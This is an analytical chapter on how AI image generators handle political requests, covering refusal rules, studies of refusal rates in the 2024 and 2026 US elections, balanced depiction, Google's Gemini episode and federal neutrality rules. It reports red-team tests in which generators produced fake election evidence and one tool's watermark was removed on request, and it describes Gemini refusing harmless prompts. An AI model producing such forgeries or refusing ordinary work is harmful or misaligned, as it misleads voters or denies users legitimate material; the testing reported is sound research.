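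## Refusing political requests as the default

A generator that refuses every political request has no slant to measure. Supporters of refusal would call that its main advantage, because a declined request adds no slanted picture to public debate. The developer also doesn't have to decide who counts as a side or which baseline to measure a picture against.

A rule of refusing political requests is simple to state and easy to check. One person with a list of prompts can test it in an afternoon, while measuring a picture's effect on opinion takes a large experiment. Users also know when the generator has refused a request, but they may never notice that a picture is slanted. During an election, refusing requests for realistic pictures of candidates also reduces the number of potential fake photographs.

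The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because the person who asked usually still needs a picture. If a generator refuses a teacher's request for "an illustration of the abortion debate", the teacher will probably use a stock photograph or an image from another generator, and either may be slanted. The argument about fake photographs is stronger, but it supports refusing far fewer requests.

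### Deception and partisanship

There are two separate grounds for refusing a political picture, deception and partisanship, and either can occur without the other. Developers and critics often treat political pictures as one category. A picture is deceptive if viewers could take it as evidence that a real person did something they didn't do, or that an event happened when it didn't. A picture is partisan if it favours one side of a contested issue.

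| | Viewers could take it as evidence | Viewers are unlikely to take it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a side | A realistic photo of a named candidate accepting an envelope of cash | A painted poster for a pro-life march |
| Favours no side | A realistic photo of a fire at a named town's polling station | A line drawing of a ballot box |

Deception and partisanship also need different remedies. Turning a fake photograph into a cartoon makes it less deceptive, but a cartoon of men storming a border fence is as partisan as a photorealistic version. A generator that makes one fake bribery photo for each party treats the parties equally, but both photos are still deceptive.

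Some requests are hard to classify because deception depends on how somebody uses the picture. The prompt "A photo of migrants climbing a fence at night" names no person or place, and the picture could illustrate a novel. It becomes deceptive when somebody posts it as last night's news. The generator receives only the prompt, so a developer who wants to prevent every such misuse would have to refuse nearly all requests for realistic pictures of current affairs.

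### How a generator decides to refuse

The crudest way to refuse political requests is to block a list of words. When AlgorithmWatch tested generators, Midjourney blocked every prompt containing "Trump", although many people share that name. A word list also misses prompts that describe Trump without naming him, such as one asking for the former property developer with the red tie.

A classifier is a more flexible option. It is trained on examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, and it scores each new request. The generator refuses requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 political requests are for deceptive pictures, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The generator then refuses 45 deceptive requests and about 48 harmless ones, so more than half of the refusals are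 mistakes. Lowering the threshold catches more deceptive requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Developers can also have a language model judge the request against a written policy. The model can distinguish a president from a playing card, but its judgement may vary. In tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, one version of ChatGPT declined to forge a Homeland Security memo and instead offered a version with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark. It refused to remove the watermark, but a faster version of ChatGPT removed it on request, as Ahmed reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

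A refusal rule that mentions no party can still affect one side more, as the violence filter did when it removed fence pictures but no counter pictures. If 40 of 100 posters for gun rights would show a gun, compared with 10 of 100 for gun control, a ban on firearms would stop four times as many gun rights posters. A ban on medical imagery could stop more posters against abortion than for it.

Mistaken refusals can also affect one side more than the other. If the labelled examples of "hateful" pictures come mostly from one side's campaigns, a classifier may learn to associate that side's ordinary symbols with hate. In the test by Motoki and colleagues, ChatGPT refused three right-wing pictures and no left-wing ones. An imbalance like this could explain the difference, although the test couldn't show the cause.

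### Three platforms during the 2024 election

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) provides the longest systematic record of refusals. The study started with 200 headlines about eight American politicians, from both high-quality and low-quality news sites. A language model turned each headline into a prompt for a photograph and then reworded it slightly to make a second prompt. Greene and colleagues sent all 400 prompts to three platforms every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024, or 7,200 requests per platform.

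| Platform | Model | Requests blocked | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DALL-E 3 | 17.04% | Mostly between 15 and 20% each week |
| Stability AI | Stable Image Core | 14.76% | Almost none until late October, then about 64% |
| StarryAI | RealVisXL | 0% | No blocking |

OpenAI and Stability AI have similar averages, but their users had very different experiences. Two weeks before the election, Stability AI's blocking rate rose to about 85 times the previous week's rate. It stayed high until two weeks after the vote, and Greene and colleagues found no announced policy change to explain the increase. A tester who found the platform permissive in mid-October would have found it strict a week later.

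OpenAI's refusals were hard to predict. When it blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version only 25 percent of the time, which isn't far above its overall block rate. Most of the prompts it blocked at least once got through in more than half of the weeks. Stability AI was much more consistent. When it blocked one version, it also blocked the reworded version 96 percent of the time.

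OpenAI's second safeguard was a rewriting step that removed politicians' names from prompts. "Tim Walz" became "a Caucasian male politician", and only 1 percent of the rewritten prompts still contained a name. Users received a campaign scene with a stranger in it. This prevented most fake photographs of candidates without refusing requests, but it also made the tool useless for honest pictures of them.

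### Refusals by candidate

Greene and colleagues report that during the late October jump, Stability AI blocked 96 percent of prompts about the four people on the presidential tickets (Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris and Tim Walz). It blocked 31.5 percent of those about the other four politicians, all Democrats: Joe Biden, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear. OpenAI blocked prompts about the two groups at nearly the same rate, 14.5 and 14 percent, though it blocked prompts about Biden more often than others.

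In the last week of October, the ranking of politicians by how much Stability AI blocked them was Walz, Trump, Vance, Harris, Shapiro, Biden, Kelly, Beshear. The two parties' tickets are mixed in the ranking, so it gives no sign that the filter favoured either one.

Stability AI's filter seems to have reacted to the person's name rather than to what the person was doing. It blocked Walz the most and Beshear the least, even though the two men appeared in much the same kinds of scene. Few headlines about either man existed in the summer of 2024, so the researchers took headlines about Harris and changed the name to produce all 25 of Walz's headlines and 22 of Beshear's.

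Only three prompts failed every week, and all three came from headlines hostile to Democrats. OpenAI always blocked one about Harris staging a coup against Biden. Stability AI always blocked one about Kelly's daughter deleting posts about drugs and sex, and another about Shapiro being accused of sexism and covering up sexual harassment. The words "coup", "drugs" and "sexual harassment" are a simpler explanation for these blocks than protection for Democrats. Six of the eight politicians were Democrats, so three prompts picked at random would all be about Democrats about 42 percent of the time (0.75³).

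The study wasn't designed to compare the parties, because each politician's prompts came from different news stories. A stricter test would keep the scene the same and swap the names, for example by asking for an image of Vance staging a coup against Trump.

### Public figures at a protest

Developers have since relaxed many of these restrictions. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, depicted all fifteen. Meta AI blocked only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's generator, then based on GPT-4o, allowed about half, including Vance, Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Gemini had been among the strictest, but after an update that month it made realistic pictures of Biden,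 Trump and others.

OpenAI's video app Sora was the strictest, since it showed only people who had agreed to let others use their likeness. For ChatGPT, public figures had to fill in a form if they didn't want to appear. OpenAI justified the difference by saying that realistic video has more potential to deceive. Requiring consent works well in some cases, because a candidate who wants to appear in supporters' pictures can say so, but it would also let any politician veto unflattering satire.

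The test used one scene, and CJR doesn't compare the parties. A picture of Vance at a protest could be a joke, an illustration or a lie, so the results show how readily a generator depicts real people, not how often it helps someone deceive.

### Fake evidence of election fraud

The Brennan Center's tests deal more directly with deception. In spring 2026, its researchers asked six image generators for pictures supporting common false claims about American elections. All six produced some, including images of a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

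Chatbots handled the same claims much better in conversation. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, says in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even when pressed. Most also declined to write a hundred prompts for fake evidence, though Grok did not. A product can therefore dispute a false claim in text and still help to illustrate it.

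The centre repeated its image tests in October 2026 and published the results as *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). The title overstates the results. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that one company made real improvements, two made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the rest changed little. Meta AI drew a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to draw in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures looked more realistic and no longer had a visible watermark, but they kept an invisible one.

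Only OpenAI improved. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. For the Homeland Security memo, the fast version drew a cartoon and the slower one refused.

That improvement doesn't seem to extend to pictures of candidates. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published a week before the vote, reports that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. Both findings can be true because a rule about ballots and polling stations doesn't cover an embarrassing scene with a candidate. In a 2024 test with different prompts, Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that four generators produced election disinformation in 41 percent of 160 attempts. The two percentages aren't comparable, but neither is evidence that developers have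 made deceptive pictures hard to get.

In some apparent refusals, the generator still made the picture but changed a detail. When the researchers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew ordinary letters instead of ballots. They gave that picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. That is a good argument for staged photographs like this one, because a forger has only one detail to change.

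The false claims in these tests were about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. Norden says the Trump administration repeats many falsehoods about elections, so refusing to illustrate them would probably frustrate more of its supporters than its opponents. This would count against the rule if neutrality means equal effects. Patten defines neutrality as equal treatment, which would make the rule neutral as long as the generator also refuses forged evidence from the other side, such as a photo of Republican officials shredding ballots.

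### OpenAI's limit on campaign material

Rules can restrict some political images without banning all of them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using the company's products for "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use them for planning, translation, everyday writing and internal briefings.

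Under a separate rule on deception, ChatGPT draws scenes of election interference, and scenes that might discourage voting, as cartoons. OpenAI says this allows illustration and social commentary, but the company prohibits using even a cartoon to interfere with an election or keep people from voting.

The campaign rule depends on quantity and purpose, and neither is visible in a single prompt. A request for a pro-choice rally poster looks the same whether it comes from a student who will print it once or an organisation making ten thousand variations for different groups of voters. OpenAI can enforce such a rule by monitoring accounts, but not with a filter that checks one request at a time. The announcement also doesn't specify how much messaging counts as "scaled". Whether the rule covers an issue can change too. Abortion is usually a subject of general debate, but once a state puts it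 to a vote, a mass campaign about it becomes advocacy on a ballot measure.

Like the invented ban on firearms, this rule could affect the parties unequally. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts spending on AI-made ads in the 2026 American midterms at $137 million. Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88 percent of it, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). If every developer perfectly enforced a ban on campaign material, Republicans would have to replace far more advertising than Democrats would.

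That figure measures ad spending, which a few expensive ads can dominate, so it doesn't show how many requests a ban would stop. The imbalance could also reverse at the next election if Democrats adopt the same tools. Developers should still know about the imbalance before calling a ban neutral, and should publish refusals by party where they can identify the party.

### When refusals give way to reframing

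Refusals can be inconsistent and unequal, but *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* suggests that a generator with fewer of them is not necessarily less biased. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about pictures, seven of them from China. They used 200 images on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests of 2019, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English.

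They recorded refusals separately from what they call state-aligned framing, meaning an answer that advances the Chinese government's account. In one of their examples, a model calls the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks "a military parade". In another, an answer presents detention facilities in Xinjiang as vocational training centres. Neither answer contains an apology or a warning, so a tester who counted only refusals would miss both.

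Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, explicit refusals fell, but more of the answers repeated the Chinese state's framing. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such framing, and this held within every model, including the two from outside China.

Yang and colleagues used two AI judges, whose labels matched the majority of three human experts in 89.2 percent of sampled cases. The comparison between generations is less secure than the labels because it rests on four small models that also differ in size and, in one case, design. The study can't show whether Alibaba intended the change or whether removing a refusal caused the framing.

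It also tested descriptions of existing images, not the generation of new ones. The equivalent for a generator would be a user who asks for "a detention camp in Xinjiang" and gets a bright classroom. With a refusal, the user would have known that something was missing, but with the classroom they would notice only if they already knew what to expect. A developer who relaxes a refusal rule should therefore measure the slant of the pictures the generator now makes, because refusal counts don't measure it.

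### Satire, teaching and advocacy

Refusing all political requests would stop a lot of legitimate speech. CJR describes how Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, answered a video by Trump with AI videos of a "cartoonishly oafish" Vance. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York, published an ad that showed him driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper. Viewers were unlikely to mistake either for a record of real events. Both are partisan, as political satire and campaign advertising normally are.

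Cartoons answer only part of this objection. Satirists have long used them, but some parody depends on looking realistic, and Cuomo's ad would have been a different ad as a drawing. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the Tow Center, argues, by contrast, that politicians who openly use AI video are normalising a technique that will do harm in malicious hands. Her argument is a reason to label Cuomo's ad clearly, but a weak reason to refuse to make it.

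Refusing political requests broadly hurts teachers more than it seems to. A class on propaganda needs examples of it, and a pupil comparing how two parties depict immigration needs a slanted image from each. These lessons depend on the images being deliberately partisan. A generator that refuses to make them keeps pupils from material that their teacher would have helped them analyze.

Refusal is also harder on groups with little money. AI is cheap enough that candidates for minor offices and local political groups now use it, according to a Republican strategist in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. A national party can hire an illustrator if a generator refuses its request, but a tenants' association may have to go without. Tenants' associations managed without these tools before 2022, but their opponents' advertising agencies now have them.

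### Users who go elsewhere

During the 2024 election, users OpenAI turned away could try StarryAI, which blocked nothing, and in 2025 they could try Grok. If only one company refuses political requests, it may mostly send its users to less careful competitors, whose images may be more slanted or deceptive than the ones it declined to make.

Greene and colleagues give a partial reply. They argue that most people lack the hardware or knowledge to run an open model themselves, and they cite research that ordinary users, not organised influence campaigns, produce most of the misleading political content on social media. Even Russian and Iranian operations have used OpenAI's tools. Inconvenience might therefore stop many people. OpenAI said it had rejected over 250,000 requests to depict members of the two tickets in the month before the 2024 election, but nobody knows how many of those users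 gave up and how many tried another service. The argument is also weaker for StarryAI, which was another commercial service, than for open models.

Whether the inconvenience of a refusal does any good depends on the reason for refusing. The public is better off if it stops half of the people who want a fake photo of a candidate taking a bribe, but when half of the people who want a poster for a march give up, they have lost something and it is unclear who has gained.

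Labeling AI images is less restrictive than refusing to make them, but for now it can't replace refusal where a convincing fake could do serious harm. Twenty-eight American states have laws on AI in political ads, and most require disclosure instead of banning the ads. Yet Rogelberg reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. California has required digital labels in generated images since August 2026, but Ahmed found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) that most chatbots don't check for them. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

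### Where refusal remains defensible

Refusal is easiest to defend for realistic pictures that work only if viewers believe them, such as a forged government memo, a photo of invented ballot fraud or a picture of a named candidate committing a crime. Honest users lose little, because a cartoon or a clearly marked example is usually enough for a lesson, a joke or a news story about fakes. The harm may also be impossible to undo if the picture appears the day before a vote.

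Refusing bulk campaign material is easier to defend. A developer has some reason not to mass-produce advertising for any party, but that reason applies to accounts that generate it in quantity and doesn't justify refusing a request for one poster.

Requests such as "an illustration of the abortion debate" and "a poster for gun rights" concern contested issues but involve no false claim about a real person or event. Refusing them removes useful pictures without showing that the alternatives are less slanted. If a developer refuses some of these requests, such as those for hateful imagery, it should test matching requests from both sides and publish how many it refuses from each.

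The generator should also show a plain notice of the refusal and the rule that applied. Users who learn that the word "ballot" triggered a fraud filter can rephrase an innocent request or complain about the rule, which they can't do if the generator silently gives them a picture of ordinary letters instead.

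## Showing both sides as the default

A developer who stops refusing requests such as "gun control" still has to decide what its image generator should draw. One obvious option is balanced depiction, which means showing more than one side's view within one picture or across several. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, written answers that gave each side a paragraph did best by the standard of maximum equal approval. Google has a similar aim for its assistant, Gemini, and expects users asking about divisive topics to want "a balanced presentation of multiple points of view" unless they have asked for a specific one. An assistant can do this easily in text, and there are at least three ways to attempt it with pictures.

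### Three forms of balance

Both sides can appear in one scene. For "gun control", the generator might draw a public meeting in a school gym, where a woman with a photograph of her dead son sits across the aisle from a man in a shooting club jacket. They share the same light, so the generator can't make one side sunny and the other gloomy. But it still has to choose a viewpoint, and the scene suggests the two are willing to listen to each other, which some campaigners would dispute.

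A split picture might show the mother at home with the photograph in the left panel and a father teaching his daughter to shoot at a range in the right. Each panel can fully show one side's view, which a shared scene can't do. However, the dividing line implies that there are exactly two positions. Somebody could also crop the picture and post one half, and the generator would then have supplied a one-sided picture.

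The generator can also return several different pictures. For "gun control", these might be the mother, the shooting range, a shop clerk running a background check, and a woman on a remote farm with a rifle by the door. No single picture has to be neutral, and the set can show more than two positions. But a slide or leaflet usually has room for only one picture, so the audience sees only the one the user picked.

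This kind of variety can help the person choosing. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 29 participants built collages with several experimental interfaces, one of which suggested more detailed versions of a prompt. When one participant asked for "a gun owner", it suggested an elderly man polishing his grandfather's antique shotgun, and the participant said they hadn't thought of collectors. Another, working on "a gun control advocate", liked a suggestion that put the advocate in a community discussion, because the earlier pictures had all looked like portraits.

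### What can still tilt a balanced scene

An image of a town meeting in a gym can show both sides and still favour one. If a mother on one side sits in the foreground, she is larger and in sharper focus, and viewers see the man on the other side from roughly where she sits. Six people on her side of the aisle and two on his would suggest that most of the town agrees with her. Equal numbers would suggest an even split, which may be wrong too. Expressions can also favour one side, because a calm person usually looks more reasonable than a shouting one.

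Current generators can write legible signs, so the wording of signs can also slant an image. "Protect our children" on one side's placard is a goal that nearly everybody shares, while "Hands off my guns" on the other's is a demand. It would be fairer to give each side slogans it would write for itself. An image is also slanted if one side's signs are legible and the other's are scribbles, because viewers can read only one side's position.

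A tester can separate the effect of the signs from that of the arrangement by swapping only the placards, much as Mosaffa and colleagues changed only a politician's smile. Suppose each version's score is the share of a panel who say it favours gun control minus the share who say it favours gun rights. The original scores 0.30 and the swapped version −0.10. If the two effects add up, the arrangement shifts the score by 0.20 towards whichever side has the better position, and the wording of the signs adds 0.10 for gun control. The arrangement has the larger effect, so the developer would know to fix the seating first.

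A generator could avoid most of these problems by drawing two crowds facing each other across a street, with police in between. The crowds would be the same size, with matching expressions, and neither would be in the foreground. But in Entman's terms, this picture defines the problem as the quarrel itself and implies that the remedy is for everyone to calm down. It leaves out gun deaths, self-defence and the content of the laws. It also leaves out the many American gun owners who support background checks, because they belong in neither crowd.

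The same composition would work for a carbon tax, a school curriculum or a new mosque if only the signs were changed. A pupil who asked for pictures of ten contested issues would get ten confrontations. No party would gain much from that, but the pupil would learn that politics consists of people shouting at each other. The picture of the clerk running a background check is better in this respect because it shows a gun control law in use. Some campaigners would still object that it makes the existing law look adequate.

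There is also some evidence that pictures convey a side more easily than neutrality. Lee and colleagues developed a method for turning news articles into image specifications and tested it on 907 Korean articles, each labelled supportive, neutral or opposed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the specifications, and neither it nor the image generator was given the labels. Gemini was then given each article together with a picture and predicted the label.

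| Article's stance | Score with the publisher's photograph | Score with the generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 0.730 | 0.780 |
| Neutral | 0.659 | 0.649 |
| Opposed | 0.788 | 0.813 |

These scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of each kind of article that the model found with how often it was right when it chose that label. The generated pictures raised the scores for articles that took a side and lowered the score for neutral ones by only 0.01. Neutral articles were also the hardest to classify without pictures, so the pictures explain little of the difficulty. The scores can't show whether the pictures for neutral articles looked partisan or the model misread them. Still, carefully specifying the people, objects, light and camera angle in the pictures did not make neutrality easier to recognise.

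### Balance across several pictures

Suppose the generator has two kinds of picture for "gun control", one from each side, and draws each with a probability of one half. A user who gets one picture always gets a one-sided picture. With four independent pictures, the chance that all of them fall on the same side is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 = 12.5%

The calculation includes a factor of 2 because either side could get all four pictures. Half of the sets would contain three pictures from one side and one from the other, and only 37.5 percent would split evenly. With eight pictures, the chance of a completely one-sided set falls to 0.8 percent, but few tools return that many.

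The chance of a one-sided set rises if one side is more likely to appear. If 80 percent of the pictures come from one side, about 41 percent of sets of four are one-sided (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴). The chance also rises if the pictures aren't independent. DALL-E 3 gave Elhosary near-identical pictures in each set of four, and a generator that did this would give nearly every user a one-sided set, even if its total output were balanced.

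A developer can remove chance by fixing the mix of positions before any images are generated. For an issue with two sides, the model that rewrites the prompt could write two versions from each side, so every set of four images would divide evenly. For an issue with four positions, it could write one version for each. If it instead chose among four equally likely positions at random for each image, only 9.4 percent of sets would include all four (4!/4⁴).

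A developer can alternate between sides from one user to the next so that the totals match, but a user who gets a single picture still sees only one side's view. Whether that is good enough depends on who sees the pictures. If thirty pupils each generate a picture and pin it to the classroom wall, the display will probably show both sides well. But when a teacher generates one picture for a slide, the class sees only one side, even if the pictures are balanced across all users.

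### What the mix should match

The calculation assumed equal shares, but a developer could also match the mix to public opinion, to how often things happen, or to what experts think. If a generator made twenty pictures suggesting a cause of global warming, these standards would produce very different mixes of pictures pointing to human activity, such as power station chimneys, and pictures pointing to natural change, such as a blazing sun.

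| Standard | Twenty pictures of climate change |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 suggest a human cause and 10 a natural one |
| Public opinion | 12 and 8, in a country where 60 percent of people accept a human cause |
| Expert judgement | All 20 suggest a human cause |
| Real-world frequency | Mostly ordinary traffic, heating and farming, with an occasional flood or fire |

The row for experts is based on *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change* (2021), a review of the scientific literature by Lynas, Houlton and Perry. At that level of agreement, fewer than one in a hundred pictures in a proportional mix would show a natural cause.

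If image generators matched public opinion, they would depict the cause of global warming differently in neighbouring countries, and the depiction could change after a successful advertising campaign. If they instead matched how often things happen, they would hide much of the problem, because a rise in sea level of a few millimetres a year is invisible on any ordinary day. For guns, matching frequency would produce pictures that neither side uses. More than half of American gun deaths are suicides, but campaigners for gun control more often show school shootings, and their opponents more often show burglars.

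Research on news coverage gives a strong reason not to give both sides equal space when the facts are settled. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained it. Scientists were far less divided than this coverage suggested. This fault, usually called false balance, came from a professional norm of fairness and did not require reporters to be biased.

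False balance can mislead people even when they have the correct numbers. For *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Koehler told participants how many experts took each position on a question. Some participants also read a comment from an expert on each side. The paired comments made strong agreement among experts look weaker. If pictures work the same way, a caption such as "nearly all climate scientists agree" wouldn't fully correct a split picture showing one scientist from each side.

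Newspapers have largely stopped giving false balance to disputes over whether humans contribute to climate change. *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) covers 4,856 articles from newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and about 90 percent of them represented the human contribution accurately. But a developer who adopted a rule of equal shares for every disagreement would reintroduce false balance.

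More importantly, the criticism applies only where evidence can settle the question. No survey of scientists can establish whether a country should have a carbon tax or how much risk to accept in exchange for the right to own a rifle. An editor who called it false balance to include both sides of those questions would be misusing the term. So expert judgement should decide what a picture implies about the cause of warming, but not whose concerns appear in a picture of climate policy.

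For these value questions, equal shares and shares proportional to public opinion still produce different pictures. If 90 percent of people support a policy, opponents would get half of the pictures under equal shares but only a tenth under proportional shares. With proportional shares, about two thirds of sets of four pictures would leave opponents out (0.9⁴ = 0.66). Equal shares make more sense for an issue with two large camps, such as gun control in the United States, than for one where a small minority disagrees with everyone else.

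### Gemini in February 2024

Google ran into trouble with a different kind of mix, in the people its images showed. In early February 2024, it added pictures of people to Gemini, using the image model Imagen 2, and about three weeks later it withdrew them. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity.

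According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model became much more cautious than Google had intended, so it refused some harmless prompts. The inaccurate pictures included Nazi soldiers drawn as people of colour. Google paused the generation of all pictures of people.

Raghavan mentions only tuning, not adding words to users' prompts. Shaw and colleagues refer to reports that Gemini rewrote prompts to make the people in its images more diverse. Prompt rewriting could produce such images, but Google's explanation doesn't confirm that it did.

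Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the bias was "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers who wrote in English. According to Quartz, Google product director Dave Citron credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and "clear product principles". In *New in Gemini*, Google told users that "you remain in control of the creative process".

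The relaunched version didn't support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors or very violent scenes, according to NBC Los Angeles. Free users got the feature later, as 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported. The Tow Center found that by 2025 Gemini had begun to make realistic pictures of politicians.

The Gemini episode concerned ancestry and sex, but both of Google's mistakes have equivalents in the depiction of political views. "A poster for a pro-life march" should clearly not show a range of views, and a generator that added pro-choice placards would be overcorrecting in the same way. A generator that had learned to treat every mention of abortion as sensitive might refuse to draw the poster at all.

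Raghavan proposes showing a range when the prompt leaves the matter open and following the prompt when it doesn't. Shaw and colleagues doubt that these cases are always easy to tell apart. Many people objected to Gemini's non-white Founding Fathers, but audiences acclaimed *Hamilton*, a musical that cast people of colour in those roles. The difference may be that theatregoers knew the purpose of the casting, while Gemini changed what its users had asked for without explaining why.

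Shaw and colleagues built an imitation of the Gemini approach to see how people react to it. GPT-3.5 rewrote each prompt to specify each person's descent and gender, following instructions that had reportedly leaked from DALL-E, and an open model drew the result. Participants felt less in control than with a plain generator. One rejected varied pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution because they "looked like modern people were slapped into the wrong time period". Participants didn't mention diversity any more often than with the plain generator when explaining why they had added a picture to their collage. The study had few participants, mostly students, and everyone used the plain generator first, which makes the comparison less certain.

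### Added diversity in 8,700 pictures of politicians

AlgorithmWatch saw the same technique in the 8,700 pictures it generated in March and April 2024 with Midjourney 6, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. It inserted the names of German candidates for the European Parliament into four gender-neutral prompts in English and German, such as "X gives a speech to a crowd".

DALL-E 3's rewriting step turned a seven-word prompt about the candidate Martin Häusling into a long description of a dinner, which programmers could read but people using the ordinary interface couldn't. In it, a middle-aged "Caucasian" man talked to his team of two women, one Middle Eastern and one Black, and two men, one Hispanic and one South Asian. The rewriter had added variety only among the supporting characters. That is reasonable for a prompt about a real white politician, but it also shows that a picture can include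 a diverse group and still focus on one person.

The added variety didn't remove the stereotypes. Across the collection, female politicians were consistently young, white and thin, while male politicians were often in their fifties with beards and large chins. Some names produced images of angry-looking people, which AlgorithmWatch suggests could reflect anti-Muslim bias.

AlgorithmWatch's headline goes further and states that the companies' efforts to hide bias make it worse. The experiment can't establish that, because AlgorithmWatch didn't compare pictures with and without the rewriting. It also chose not to count the stereotypes, since judging age, gender and race from a picture is unreliable. Its evidence does show that a company can change the mix of people in the pictures without telling users. A user who doesn't know about the added instruction can't tell whether the people at the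 dinner table reflect the training data, the developer's policy or chance.

### The American neutrality test

The Gemini pictures later became part of the case for a federal rule. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that restricts which AI models federal agencies may buy. Its introduction criticizes one model for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another for refusing to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements.

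The order requires large language models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't skew answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

This test would allow an image that echoes the user's wording, because the user prompted the echo. It would also allow an unintended tilt from the training data, which is the weakness of neutrality of aim. A hidden instruction to diversify the people in images would probably fail, but a disclosed one might pass, since the order lets vendors comply by publishing their system prompts. The test doesn't require a model to show both sides. The only dogma the order names is one that American conservatives oppose, so a progressive could reasonably doubt that the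 order itself is neutral.

The test probably doesn't cover image generators, although two of the order's three examples involve pictures. The order applies to large language models, which it defines by their ability to produce "natural-language responses". A program that produces only pictures doesn't fit this definition, but a chat model that rewrites a prompt before passing it to such a program does. The order might therefore cover the rewriting step, where a Black woman is added to the dinner table, but not the generation of the picture.

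The order left other kinds of model to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. In December 2025, OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which keeps the neutrality test but drops the words "such as DEI". For tools that generate images, voice or several media together, agencies must use the guidance to inform their documentation requirements "where practicable". They may also apply the full contract terms to such tools. Assistants that produce both text and images are hard to classify, because they fit the definition of a language model but also resemble the "multimodal" tools that OMB lists separately.

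The documentation could still be useful. OMB suggests that agencies with greater concerns ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as a test of paired prompts on political topics. An agency buying an image generator could likewise ask for pictures of "gun control" and "gun rights". But the vendor would run the test, and Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves and asks agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable.

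In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, initially proposed a broader draft contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered AI systems in general, so image generators would have been hard to exclude. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) quotes the clause's requirement that an "AI system must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool".

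The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, is narrower. It covers language models, chatbots and similar products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to ensure factual answers, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

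The Pentagon, by contrast, has kept the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language for enforcing them. These rules apply to what the government buys, so a company can still choose any default for the public. A federal employee who asks a chatbot to illustrate "gun control" may be using a system that has to meet a neutrality rule, but that rule was written for the chatbot's text.

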